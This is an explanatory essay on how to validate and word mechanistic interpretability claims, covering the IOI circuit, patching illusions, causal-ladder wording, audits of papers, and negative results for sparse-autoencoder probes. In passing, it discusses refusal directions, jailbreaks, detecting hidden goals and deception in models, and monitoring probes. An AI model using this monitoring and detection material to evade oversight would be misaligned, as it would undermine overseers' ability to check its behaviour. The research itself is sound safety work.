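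The IOI circuit passed when the researchers chose K at random or removed a whole class of heads. It failed when they built K one head at a time, searching for the worst case. The largest gap was 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The faithfulness score is also 87%, by coincidence. The sets they found mixed heads from several classes and mostly had no obvious interpretation. The simpler circuit did about as badly in this search, but it also failed the easier tests.

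The circuit did better on minimality, the requirement that it contain no unnecessary parts. For every head, Wang and colleagues found a set of other heads such that, once those were removed, removing the head as well changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. This is a low threshold, and it shows only conditional necessity, since some heads matter only after the researchers have disabled others.

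### Patching one direction

Wang and colleagues mostly replaced the outputs of whole heads. To learn what information a head carries, researchers often patch a subspace instead, meaning one or a few directions within an activation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that such a patch can change the output as expected even when researchers have identified the wrong subspace.

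In an invented example, an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 when the answer is Mary and −1 when it is John, but no later component uses it. The second is 0 on every real sentence, although a later component would switch the answer to Mary if it were 1. A researcher suspects that the diagonal direction, which weights the two numbers equally, controls the answer, and patches it from a Mary sentence, (1, 0), into a John sentence, (−1, 0). The patch gives the John activation the Mary activation's value along the diagonal, which turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1). The answer changes to Mary because the second number is now 1.

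The patch worked, yet on real sentences neither number carries the answer through to the output, because the first has no effect on the output and the second never varies. Makelov and colleagues call the second route a dormant parallel pathway. They ask for additional evidence that the subspace is the one the model uses, but they don't reject subspace patching. In the example, patching each number separately would have exposed the problem, because neither patch would have changed the answer.

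Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that Makelov and colleagues define an illusion too broadly, so that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions. They attribute the cases seen in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces, but credit the examples with advancing the field. Even if Wu and colleagues are right about the definition, a changed output is not enough to show that a direction carries information in normal operation.

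For the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, the dispute matters more for narrower claims about which direction inside an attention head carries a name or its position than for the choice of heads.

### Specificity

Removing a component may damage a behaviour because the component contributes to that behaviour specifically or to the model's behaviour in general. Wang and colleagues did not systematically test whether the 26 heads also matter for unrelated tasks.

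*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) shows how incomplete a role claim can be even after a check of this kind. Quirke, a researcher at the company Martian, studied attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral) as the models answered short questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times.

The clearest case was clock arithmetic in Qwen. Ablating five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, cutting its probability to about 15% of its former value. On the other kinds of question, the log-probability fell by at most 0.486, leaving at least about 62% of the probability. A probe could read task information from the selected heads. Restoring the leading head's normal activation over the words of the question repaired 82% of the ablation damage. By the usual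 standards, a researcher might write that the head represents the requested operation.

Quirke then copied that head's activation from a question about adding times into a matching question about subtracting them. If the activation carried the instruction to add, the patch should have made the sum more likely. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, but a control patch from a question that also asked for subtraction raised it by 1.338. The patch had changed something broad about the context. Without the control, the result would have looked like evidence that the patch had transferred the addition operation.

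Quirke lists nine representative heads or sets of heads. Eight failed the transfer test, and the test did not apply to the ninth, which mattered only while the model was producing its answer. The full test covered roughly 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type, and most results for heads are point estimates without confidence intervals.

The failures could also reflect a weak test. To check this, Quirke injected a direction already known to carry a task. The injection raised the success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. The transfer tests are closer to the second case. In a small network trained for the purpose, a similar intervention did override an explicit instruction, but only in one of three training runs. Quirke therefore doesn't claim that these models lack portable instructions.

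The test is also strict, because a head can contribute to a subtraction without containing a "subtract" instruction that would work elsewhere. The failures are evidence against claims such as "this head represents addition", but not against "ablating these heads harms clock arithmetic more than the other tasks we tried".

### Rival explanations

An explanation can pass every test so far while a different one passes them equally well. Statisticians call a problem identifiable if the evidence, given enough of it, singles out one answer. Méloux and colleagues apply the idea to interpretability by treating an explanation as a simplified model that answers questions about the network, such as what would happen if someone removed a certain head. They score an explanation e by its average error over the questions:

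L(e) = average of D(network's true answer, answer given by e)

D measures how far apart the two answers are. The problem is identifiable if exactly one permitted explanation has the lowest L. Two explanations that each get 95 of 100 questions right have the same 5% error, but they may disagree about every question outside the hundred.

More data of the same kind doesn't help when the problem is not identifiable. In the model with two identical circuits, either one will score 100% for sufficiency however many sentences the researcher tries. The researcher can learn more by removing one circuit from the whole model and seeing that the behaviour survives. Méloux and colleagues recommend such targeted interventions where a network has redundant routes. Where a method such as probing is so flexible that many explanations fit, they recommend restricting the kinds of explanation it can return. If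 several explanations still fit, researchers should report all of them.

Simplicity is another possible tiebreaker. In *Evaluating explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on the philosophy of science for a set of virtues for judging explanations of neural networks. Méloux and colleagues accept this in part but reply that virtues don't always favor one explanation. In small networks, for example, many incompatible circuits remain even after researchers select for both faithfulness and minimality.

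A published dispute about group operations shows the problem. A group operation is a rule for combining two items into a third, such as adding hours on a clock face, and small networks can learn such rules from examples. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) each explained how a network does this. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) recount in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that both papers passed peer review and reached contradictory conclusions about the mechanism. A third paper, by Wu and colleagues (2025; not the Wu who replied to Makelov), brought both accounts into one framework. It found that each was partly correct and that their results were not comparable because the experimental methods differed.

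Lan and colleagues, who include Quirke, chose the case to support their proposed auditing platform. Peer review of each paper separately was not enough here, but a single dispute can't show how common such conflicts are. Evidence that fits one account counts against another only if the two predict different results for the same experiment.

The dispute also ended, so the accounts could be distinguished, even though the earlier evidence had not done so. A report should make clear whether the claim is "we have not distinguished these explanations" or the stronger "no experiment of this kind could distinguish them".

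### How the IOI claim should read now

Wang and colleagues wrote in their abstract that their criteria pointed to gaps, and they published the failed completeness search themselves. Later work mainly changed the meaning of the 87%. A current version of the claim could be:

"We tested 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small on sentences built from 15 templates. When we replaced the other heads' outputs with averages from three-name sentences and left the MLPs intact, the 26 heads recovered 87% of the average logit difference. This percentage depends on the procedure and varies widely between sentences. The heads' behaviour fits an algorithm that discards the repeated name and copies the other. The account is incomplete, because a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal affects the 26-head circuit and the full model very differently. We have not tested whether the heads also serve unrelated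 tasks, and have not ruled out other circuits."

### Graded verdicts

Five sentences are too many for most abstracts. Mechanistic Validity, a project from 2026, offers a shorter form by assigning each claim about a circuit to one of five tiers. Its home page and its pages on verdicts and on the IOI circuit name no author, organisation or outside user, so readers should judge its verdicts on their reasoning alone. The tiers, as Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* defines them, build on one another:

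| Tier | Main evidence it adds | Example the project gives |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | A defined claim, a testable prediction and a measurement | A probe result with no intervention |
| Causally suggestive | Necessity, compared with random components | The IOI circuit |
| Mechanistically supported | Sufficiency, specificity and consistent, reliable results | The circuit GPT-2 uses for "greater than" |
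| Triangulated | Agreement between methods with different assumptions | The circuit that continues repeated sequences (the strongest candidate) |
| Validated (within scope) | A known function for every component and a confirmed new prediction | A toy network that does modular addition |

Two other verdicts are outside the sequence of tiers. A claim is "underdetermined" if the evidence fits several accounts equally well, and "disconfirmed" if the evidence contradicts it. A claim must meet every condition of a tier to enter it, and its weakest kind of evidence limits the highest tier it can reach.

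These rules have advantages over a list. They prevent a researcher from using an excellent faithfulness score to make up for an untested rival hypothesis. New evidence can lower a verdict, as Miller's results did for part of the IOI assessment, according to the project. Medicine has long graded evidence in a similar way.

The label "causally suggestive" leaves out much of what is known about the IOI circuit. It puts the circuit in the same tier as studies that ablated one head, although Wang and colleagues also tested sufficiency, because sufficiency counts only once specificity is in place. A plain list of results would show that the circuit passed its prediction test, recovered 87% under one procedure, failed the hardest completeness search, and has not been systematically tested for specificity. A safety team could use that list, but not the label, to choose its next experiment.

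Applying the rules also takes judgement. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* rates the circuit "approaching" the next tier, although the project's rules allow no positions between tiers. The case study also describes the link from the duplicate-token heads to the S-inhibition heads as never directly patched, but Wang and colleagues did patch it. Finally, it gives 87% as the drop in performance when researchers ablate the circuit, which would be evidence that the circuit is necessary. Wang and colleagues actually found that the circuit recovers 87% of performance when they ablate the other heads, which is evidence that it is sufficient. A reader who sees only the label can't discover these errors.

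A list is therefore the better primary record, and a label is useful as an index to it. The project's full verdict format comes close to combining the two, because it requires the strongest and weakest evidence, the main gap and the scope beside the tier name.

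## Wording causal claims to match the evidence

However thorough the tests behind a result, most people will meet it as one sentence, and they will judge the strength of the evidence largely by the verb. "Refusal is decodable from layer 12", "changing layer 12 affects refusal" and "layer 12 computes refusal" are easy to swap in a draft, but each needs a different kind of experiment behind it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, in *Position* (2026), sort such sentences with the causal ladder, a scheme that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed for causal questions in general. It has three rungs:

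- Association: does A go together with B?
- Intervention: does changing A change B?
- Counterfactual: in this particular case, would changing A have changed B?

Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher rung.

### Refusal on the three rungs

Joshi and colleagues work through the example of refusal, a chat model's tendency to decline harmful requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher runs 1,000 prompts and the model refuses 500 of them. One direction in layer 12 is active on half of the prompts, and the model refuses 90% of that half. In symbols, p(y | h) ≠ p(y), where y is whether the model refuses and h is the activation. Knowing h improves a guess about y, so the researcher can write that refusal is decodable from this layer.

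The researcher cannot yet write that the layer represents or computes refusal. An earlier layer might detect words about weapons, then activate the direction and trigger the refusal through separate routes. In that case, the direction would predict refusals without contributing to them.

To find out, the researcher can force the direction to be active on all 1,000 prompts. Pearl's notation for this is do(h := h̃), where h̃ is the value the researcher chooses. If the weapons explanation is right, the model still refuses 500 prompts, so p(refusal | do(h active)) is 50%, while p(refusal | h active) is 90%.

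Suppose instead that refusals rise to 800. The researcher can now write that activating the direction raised refusals from 50% to 80% on these prompts. Joshi and colleagues would still object to calling the direction "the refusal mechanism", because other parts of the model may also produce refusals. They would also object to assuming the same effect on new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals.

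The average also doesn't show how individual prompts changed. A net shift of 300 prompts from compliance to refusal could mean that 300 switched to refusal, or that 450 switched to refusal and 150 switched the other way. A question about one prompt is counterfactual: given that the model complied with this jailbreak, would it have refused if its activation had been h̃?

Pearl's procedure for answering counterfactual questions has three steps. Joshi and colleagues illustrate it with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", asking whether the model would have answered "Rome" if layer 5 had held its activation from a sentence about the Colosseum. The researcher works out which background conditions explain the actual run, changes layer 5, and computes the new answer with those conditions held fixed. They argue that ordinary activation patching performs only the second step.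 The first and third steps require a structural model, an explicit account of how the variables inside the network depend on one another. Even a sound answer would apply only to one run and would not justify the claim that "layer 5 encodes location".

This part of the ladder fits neural networks less neatly than medicine. A doctor cannot observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, but a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and everything before it identical. That seems to answer the counterfactual about the activation, but it does not answer one about a concept, such as whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful, because nobody knows which activations would have changed along with that recognition. Joshi and colleagues list as an open question when patching amounts to a true counterfactual. Until that is settled,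 a writer who has rerun individual prompts can report what happened on them, as long as the claim is about the activation and not the concept.

### Choosing the verb

For an audit of published papers, Joshi and colleagues drew up a codebook that assigns common methods and phrases to rungs. In condensed form:

| Rung | Typical evidence | Wording at this rung |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Probe accuracy, texts on which a feature is active, attention patterns | "correlates with", "predicts", "is decodable from", "activates on" |
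| Intervention | Ablation, activation patching, steering | "causally affects", "influences", "mediates", "is sufficient for" |
| Counterfactual | Tests that a component is necessary, or that no other would do | "encodes", "represents", "computes", "controls", "stores", "the circuit" |

The lower two rungs are easy to apply, but the counterfactual row mixes terms that raise different problems. "The circuit" suggests that there is only one, and elsewhere in the same paper Joshi and colleagues treat uniqueness as a separate problem from the rungs, since an experiment of the right kind can still leave several candidates. "Encodes" is a worse problem because the codebook lists it as counterfactual, while the checklist at the end of the paper gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association claim. A writer should therefore either define "encodes" or avoid it.

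Joshi and colleagues name two papers as examples of careful wording, and note that the verbs in one describe what the method does, not what the model does internally. This suggests a simple drafting habit of making the experiment the subject of the sentence. Three common overstatements show how this works.

The usual evidence for the claim "BERT encodes part-of-speech information" is a probe that identifies parts of speech with over 97% accuracy. But Hewitt and Liang showed in 2019 that probes of similar capacity can also learn labels assigned to words at random. In 2021 Elazar and colleagues removed the information that such a probe uses, and according to Joshi and colleagues, this had little effect on BERT's ability to predict words. A better sentence is "A linear probe can identify parts of speech from BERT's activations with over 97% accuracy, but removing the information it uses has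 little effect on BERT's predictions."

"Head 9.6 is the mechanism for identifying indirect objects" implies that this head, one of the name-mover heads in GPT-2 small, is necessary and is the only head with that role. Patching it shows neither. Using the evidence from the original study of the circuit, a writer could instead say, "Patching head 9.6 weakens the model's average preference for the right name on our sentences. When we disable it together with two similar heads, other heads compensate for most of the loss."

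A paper might claim that "the model represents honesty along this direction" because adding the direction makes replies more honest. But if the honest examples used to find the direction were also more formal than the dishonest ones, the direction could just as well be labeled "formality". A claim that matches the evidence, with invented details, might be: "Adding this direction at layer 12 raised the share of honest replies from 60% to 85% on 200 prompts. Our honest examples were also more formal, and we have not separated the two."

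### Stating the assumptions behind a causal claim

The verb "affects" expresses the right level of causal claim for a patching experiment, but a reader may still ask why the experiment singles out this component. The answer depends on identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for an experiment's result to single out the claimed cause. In another paper called *Position* (2026), Lin and Liu want every interpretability paper that makes a causal claim to state these assumptions.

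Lin and Liu borrow the practice of stating assumptions from econometrics. An economist who claims that a training course raised wages has to explain why the people who took it are comparable with those who did not. Economists still argue about such assumptions, but the assumptions are written down. Lin and Liu ask interpretability researchers to disclose their assumptions too, but don't ask them to adopt economists' statistical methods.

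A validation score measures what changed in an experiment, but treating that change as evidence for one cause requires assumptions. Suppose researchers ablate a few neurons and a behaviour survives. They can conclude that the model does not use the concept they were studying only if they assume that those neurons held all of it. If the concept is spread over thousands of neurons, removing a few would change little. Similarly, steering with a sparse autoencoder feature can show that the feature influences behaviour, but not that it is a basic unit of the model's own computation.

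Lin and Liu list three assumptions for activation patching. Circuit completeness means the chosen components account for all the causal routes to the behaviour. Pathway exclusivity means patching does not switch on a normally dormant parallel route. Metric sufficiency means the measured quantity reflects the behaviour of interest.

The table lists their five requirements and fills in each one for the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for indirect objects. The wording of the entries is new, but all the results come from the original paper.

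| Requirement | Entry for the indirect-object circuit |
|---|---|
| Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal | "We make a causal claim. Together with the MLP layers, 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small produce most of its preference for the right name in our sentences." |
| Name the identification strategy | "We replaced heads' activations with those from matching sentences containing three unrelated names, and measured the change in logit difference." |
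| Number the assumptions, with reasons and evidence | "(1) Metric sufficiency: the logit difference captures the behaviour, since the task is to choose between two names. It ignores all other words, and the right name had an average probability of 49%. (2) Circuit completeness: we found every head involved, since we traced the route back from the output step by step. (3) Pathway exclusivity: disabling heads does not bring others into play, which would hold if each head had a fixed role." |
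| Test each core assumption, show how far the conclusion depends on it, or say what would count against it | "(1) When we repeated the wrong name, the logit difference rose from 3.55 to 3.64 and the right name's probability from 49% to 59%. When we repeated the right name, they fell to 1.23 and 36%. The two measures agree in direction. (2) A targeted search found heads whose removal left the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart. (3) With all the name movers disabled, backup heads took over and the logit difference fell by only 5%." |
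| Discuss what changes if an assumption fails | "Assumption 2 fails in the worst case, so we describe a circuit and do not claim that it is complete. Assumption 3 fails, so a small effect from disabling a head does not show that the model never uses it. If assumption 1 failed, our results would cover only the choice between the two names." |

Wang and colleagues could have written all of this without running another experiment. They would mainly have had to change their abstract, which mentions gaps in understanding but does not say which ones. Lin and Liu's own sketch for this circuit also shows a risk in the protocol. It lists completeness and exclusivity as assumptions for the paper to state and then test, although the paper's experiments had already produced evidence against both. An author who copied the standard list from a template without checking it against the results could call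 an assumption plausible when the same paper shows it to be false.

### An audit of verbs

Joshi and colleagues checked how often wording exceeds evidence in 186 claims from 50 papers dated 2021 to 2026. They scored each claim's method and wording separately, using 1 for association, 2 for intervention and 3 for counterfactual, then subtracted the method score from the wording score to get the gap. A probe result reported with "encodes" has a gap of 2, because the method scores 1 and the wording scores 3. Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 99 (53.5%) had a positive gap. The gap was 1 for 76 claims and 2 for 23.

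In this coding, 36 of the claims rested on associations, 150 on interventions and none on counterfactual evidence. Any sentence with "represents" or "the circuit" therefore counted as overstated, whatever the experiment, so the 53.5% overstatement rate is close to a measure of how often researchers use the words in the codebook's counterfactual row. In a more lenient version, Joshi and colleagues stopped counting 12 claims as overstated because only a definite article or a conventional verb went beyond the evidence, and the rate fell to 47%.

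Claude Opus 4.5 extracted and scored the claims, while people defined the rungs and reviewed the reasoning for five sample papers. Seven models, including Opus 4.5 with a fixed prompt, then rescored the same claims using the same codebook. The share of claims rated as overstated ranged from 34.4% for DeepSeek V3 to 65.6% for Mistral Large. Opus 4.5's share was 41.9%, almost 12 points below its first result. The seven models' agreement on the rung of the wording was 0.56, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This was below the 0.6 threshold the researchers had set in advance. The published confidence interval of 44% to 63% accounts for the choice of papers but not the choice of scoring model, so the real uncertainty is wider.

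The rate was almost the same in abstracts (53.3% of 135 claims) as in the rest of the papers (52.9% of 51). Joshi and colleagues conclude that lack of space does not explain strong wording. But with only 51 claims from outside the abstracts, they could easily have missed a difference of ten points or more.

The way the coders treated hedges may also have hidden a difference. They scored "may encode" as if it said "encodes", and if a paper's abstract said "the circuit", they gave no credit for acknowledging other circuits in the discussion. Joshi and colleagues chose this approach to measure what someone skimming the paper could take away. They report that notes on only 3 of the 99 overstated claims mentioned an explicit hedge. But the coders had no separate field for hedges and noted them only in passing, so this count is probably an underestimate.

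Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the rate as evidence that the field's findings are unreliable. One paper in their sample used phrases such as "fully reverse-engineering" and scored as overstated, although several groups had independently replicated its findings. The audit supports the narrower conclusion that a reader cannot tell from the verb which experiment the researchers ran. Someone who has to act on "the model represents deception" should look up the method before deciding how much to trust the claim.

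### An audit of assumptions

Lin and Liu checked whether papers disclose identification assumptions. They picked ten well-known papers to cover four families of methods, and one coder judged each. None had a section devoted to identification assumptions. Six discussed some assumptions and four discussed none. The coder judged that in five papers the researchers offered a validation score, such as faithfulness, in place of the assumptions, and that in three more they partly did so.

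Lin and Liu then extended the audit to thirty papers, using two independent coders who saw only the title, abstract, type of method, venue and year. They report that none of the thirty contains a dedicated section on assumptions "under any rule or coder". But abstracts do not have sections, so the coders could not have found one, and the result does not show what the full papers disclose. Lin and Liu acknowledge that the coders did not read the full texts, yet they still call the absence of such sections their robust finding. Only the ten-paper audit provides evidence on whether papers contain such sections.

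The two coders often disagreed about whether ordinary limitation language counts as partial disclosure. They gave the same answer for 57% of the papers. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.26. Lin and Liu argue that the disagreement strengthens their case, because clear statements of assumptions would have been easy to recognise. That may be part of the explanation, but a vague rubric or a lack of information in abstracts would also have caused disagreement. Agreement that the papers disclose nothing would have supported their case too, so this result could hardly have counted against it.

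Reading the full texts would not have removed the difficulty. Under the heading "Missing validations and caveats", Wang and colleagues name checks on two kinds of attention head that they did not have time to run. A safety team could act on this paragraph, but it does not mention identification, and two careful coders might well classify it differently.

Lin and Liu's descriptions of individual papers need checking too. They write that Wang and colleagues patched 10 attention heads, but the circuit has 26. They also write that the paper "never engaged" with the possibility of parallel pathways, but it devotes a section to the backup heads, which are a parallel pathway. Wang and colleagues also designed their completeness test to catch redundant circuits. The audit nevertheless records no falsifiability test and no sensitivity analysis for this paper.

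Lin and Liu also misdescribe the work of Makelov and colleagues on misleading subspace patches. In one passage, they say Makelov and colleagues assumed that the patched subspace was the only cause of the effect, when the purpose of the work was to show that this assumption can fail. They describe an experiment in which a second direction, perpendicular to the first, produced the same change. But the illusion Makelov and colleagues define involves only one patched direction, which combines a disconnected direction with a dormant one.

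Makelov and colleagues also come closer to disclosing assumptions than the audit suggests. They write that patching would be a good way to locate a concept if it worked exactly when the subspace faithfully represents that concept in the model's computation. They then explain that a patch has an effect only if the direction differs between the two prompts and changing it can alter the output, and they show how an unrelated pair of directions can satisfy both conditions.

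In both cases, the mistakes make a paper appear to disclose less than it does. They weaken the counts that depend on judgement, such as how many papers substitute validation for identification, but they don't affect the finding that none of the ten has a dedicated section, which anyone can check in the papers. Lin and Liu have released their evidence for each paper, so other researchers can recode it.

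### Verbs as a convention

Joshi and colleagues argue that mismatches between wording and evidence matter because interpretability claims increasingly inform safety decisions, and people outside the field do not know its conventions. An experienced interpretability researcher might object that nobody in the field is misled, since specialists know that "encodes" often means "is decodable from" and that "the circuit" may only mean the one the paper is about. Joshi and colleagues accept that such usage is common, and attribute the mismatch to a lack of shared terms.

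There is also reason to doubt how well insiders share them. The seven models in the audit had the same codebook and worked examples, but they all agreed on the rung of the wording for only about a third of the claims. Models are not researchers, but they learned the vocabulary from researchers' papers. When "the circuit for indirect object identification" refers to Wang and colleagues' circuit, a specialist could reasonably read the phrase as a name or as a claim that the circuit is complete. Those readings lead to different expectations about what happens when someone ablates the circuit.

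A paper could define "encodes" near the start: "We say that a layer encodes a property if a linear probe can read it with at least 90% accuracy." That would solve the problem for people who read the whole paper, but those who read only the abstract would miss the definition, so the abstract needs the plainer "is decodable from". This phrase is longer and clumsier than "encodes", and an editor looking for cuts will notice it.

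Lin and Liu consider a different worry, that authors would fill an assumptions section with boilerplate. They propose that reviewers learn to tell substantive assumptions and tests from perfunctory ones. Disagreements among their coders suggest that this will be difficult without better examples of each.

### The pragmatic view of interpretability

A more fundamental objection is that causal vocabulary matters less than whether a method works. In December 2025 Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that their interpretability team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks. They were disappointed with progress in that work, including their own, and thought that most existing techniques struggled with large models, long chains of reasoning and agents in complex environments.

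They work on proxy tasks instead of aiming for full understanding. A proxy task is one that researchers can attempt on today's models, that has a measurable result, and that tracks progress towards a larger safety goal. Their examples include uncovering a hidden goal that someone has trained into a model and predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. They recommend starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and adding complexity only when those fail. On this view, measuring how much deception a detector catches is more useful than arguing over whether a feature "represents" deception. The post *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* describes a continuing debate between this position and the more ambitious aim of understanding networks fully from the bottom up, and finds merit in both.

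Joshi and colleagues reply that the pragmatic view still depends on solving the identification problem it is meant to avoid. They argue that success on a proxy task is informative about the real goal only if whatever produced the success is still present outside the proxy. Several internal explanations may fit a detector's good score, and under some of them the detector would fail on the deception that matters. The proxy therefore has to rule those explanations out, which is itself a problem of identification. Their evidence is a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues, in which probes built on sparse autoencoder features failed when the data changed.

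They also describe what a theory of identification could add. Joshi and other colleagues had earlier developed a type of sparse autoencoder that learns from pairs of texts that differ in some concepts, and proved that it recovers those concepts if the pairs vary enough. If every change of sentiment in the data comes with a change of topic, the method cannot separate the two. Because of the proof, a researcher knows this beforehand and can collect better pairs. The proof does not show that the model uses the recovered concepts, and testing that still requires an intervention.

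This is a good argument for asking what a proxy leaves open, but it does not show that causal theory answers the question better than more testing would. Kantamneni and colleagues, whose co-authors include Nanda, found the failure by trying the probes on different data, as a pragmatic researcher would. Joshi and colleagues say that identifiability makes such failures predictable, but they give no example of anyone using it to predict one in a large language model before testing. They concede that "prospective validation remains future work" and that counterfactual guarantees are exceptionally difficult to obtain. They also do not compare the effort each approach takes. A safety team with two weeks could work out identification conditions or run the detector on ten new kinds of data, and they give no evidence about which would prevent more mistakes.

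The two sides disagree less about wording than they seem to. A claim that a certain change to a prompt will stop a behaviour is a claim about an intervention, so it belongs on the ladder whether or not the researcher cares about mechanisms. In the audit of verbs, applied papers had the lowest average rate of overstated claims, at 35%, compared with 64% for papers on circuit discovery, though the audit included only seven applied papers. Joshi and colleagues cite two papers as examples of careful wording. One is a 2026 study by Kramár and colleagues, with Nanda also among the authors, of probes for monitoring Google's Gemini models. The study reports where the probes worked and where they failed to generalise, and these results can be stated without the verb "encodes".

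## Reporting failed searches and negative results

Interpretability papers often leave out three kinds of failure. An attempt to explain a model's answer may produce nothing usable. A method may work but do worse than a simpler one. A search for something dangerous may find nothing, and researchers can then present the result as reassuring without saying how likely the search was to find the danger if it existed.

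### Attempts that gave no explanation

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model at the time. Its case studies include how the model works out that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas, and how it picks a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. Near the start, the paper reports that the graphs gave "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried" and that the examples it presents are successes. It also notes that the share is difficult to quantify precisely, and "satisfying" is the researchers' own judgement.

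Even a rough success rate changes what a reader should expect. Suppose a safety team wants to know why a model gave dangerous advice. The team has one prompt to explain and about a 25% chance of success. A researcher looking for a good example can try five prompts and, if the attempts are independent, has a 76% chance (1 − 0.75⁵) of at least one success. A reader who sees only the successful example can't tell whether it came from one attempt or five.

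The failures are also unlikely to be a random sample. Lindsey and colleagues call their cases a biased sample, shaped by the limitations of their tools. If the tools work best where the computation is simple, the case studies will make the model look simpler than it is. Even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved, so success on a quarter of prompts does not mean that a quarter of the model has been explained.

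In the rhyming study, the researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the transcoder may have lacked the right features, or the model may not have been planning. Writing only "the model plans its rhymes" would hide both possibilities.

In *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) surveyed 3,575 genomics papers from 2010 to 2025 and found that 86% used a single interpretability method. Most papers reported one to three successes, and typically did not say whether the researchers had examined other cases or whether any had failed. A language model extracted this information, and one author checked a random sample of 100 papers, with 98% agreement. The survey included any paper whose abstract used terms such as "feature importance", so its percentages may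 not apply to work on the internals of language models.

Zhou, Huang and Li also ran an experiment that shows why a few successes are weak evidence that a method works. They took three models that predict where certain proteins bind to DNA and applied five methods that score each position in a sequence by its importance to the prediction. They then checked whether the highest-scoring stretch overlapped the known binding site. In one of the models, all five methods did reasonably well on an easy protein, CTCF, with a median overlap above 0.5 (1 is perfect). For two harder proteins, SP1 and TBP, the overlap was close to zero in most sequences. But even if a method found the SP1 site only 2% of the time, it would succeed on about 36 of the 1,808 sequences with a known site, and a researcher could fill a figure with those examples.

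### Losing to a simpler method

A success rate does not show whether an easier method would have done as well. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a comparison between easier methods and sparse autoencoders, in which their team had invested heavily. They chose the task of detecting harmful intent in user prompts, including prompts disguised with a jailbreak, because it mattered for reasons unrelated to interpretability.

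The researchers trained probes to detect harmful requests, using 4,046 prompts. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, and some requests that looked harmful were innocuous, for example because the user only asked how many words the text contained. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmful-looking innocuous requests of kinds that were not in the training data. The baseline was an ordinary linear probe on the activations at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, a Google chat model. The other probes could use only one or a few sparse autoencoder features. The researchers expected these to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe with few features is less able to learn accidental patterns.

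The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts. The best single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training data. A probe using about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap. The researchers also fitted a linear probe to the reconstructed activations. It scored less than 0.003 below the probe on the original activations for familiar prompts, but 0.04 to 0.05 below it for unfamiliar ones, so the reconstruction had lost information that the probe needed to generalise.

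Without the baseline, a weaker result, such as an AUROC of 0.95, could have been mistaken for a success. A detector with that score ranks a harmless prompt above a harmful one in 5% of pairs, compared with 0.1% for a detector with an AUROC of 0.999.

The autoencoders did help in one way, by exposing flaws in the training data. Their features showed that only the harmless prompts included questions, so a probe could have succeeded partly by noticing question marks. The team corrected such flaws before the comparison, which also helped the linear probe. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this slightly biased the comparison against the autoencoders, though they think simpler methods could have found the flaws given more time.

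Smith and colleagues could not identify the cause of the failure. The model may not represent harmful intent as a simple concept, or the autoencoder may have failed to learn it. They had also become unsure whether a perfect autoencoder should perform best at this task. They therefore treat their result as weak evidence on its own, and say they changed course because parallel projects on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models had also produced disappointing results. The team kept sparse autoencoders as a tool but gave fundamental research on them a lower priority, and turned to other topics, including models deliberately trained to deceive. That December, the team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advised starting with the simplest methods, which fits this experience.

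Kantamneni and colleagues reported in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that autoencoder probes sometimes beat ordinary methods on individual datasets, but adding the probes to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they recall being "initially tricked" by promising results that disappeared once they found a strong enough baseline. A report should therefore name the baseline and state how much effort went into it.

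Later evidence has mostly pointed the same way. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used synthetic data whose true features are known. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. However, Smith and colleagues cite work by Bricken and colleagues that found a slight advantage for autoencoders in detecting biology-related misuse.

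*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to this way of judging the field. It argues that competition with black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, rewards higher scores rather than understanding. This is a reason to state precisely what failed. If a dictionary loses a comparison on harmful-intent detection, that is little evidence about whether it helps to explain a circuit. But a paper that recommends its method for detection should include the comparison.

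### What a clean search is worth

"We found no deception feature" means little without a detection rate, the probability that the search would have found such a feature if one existed.

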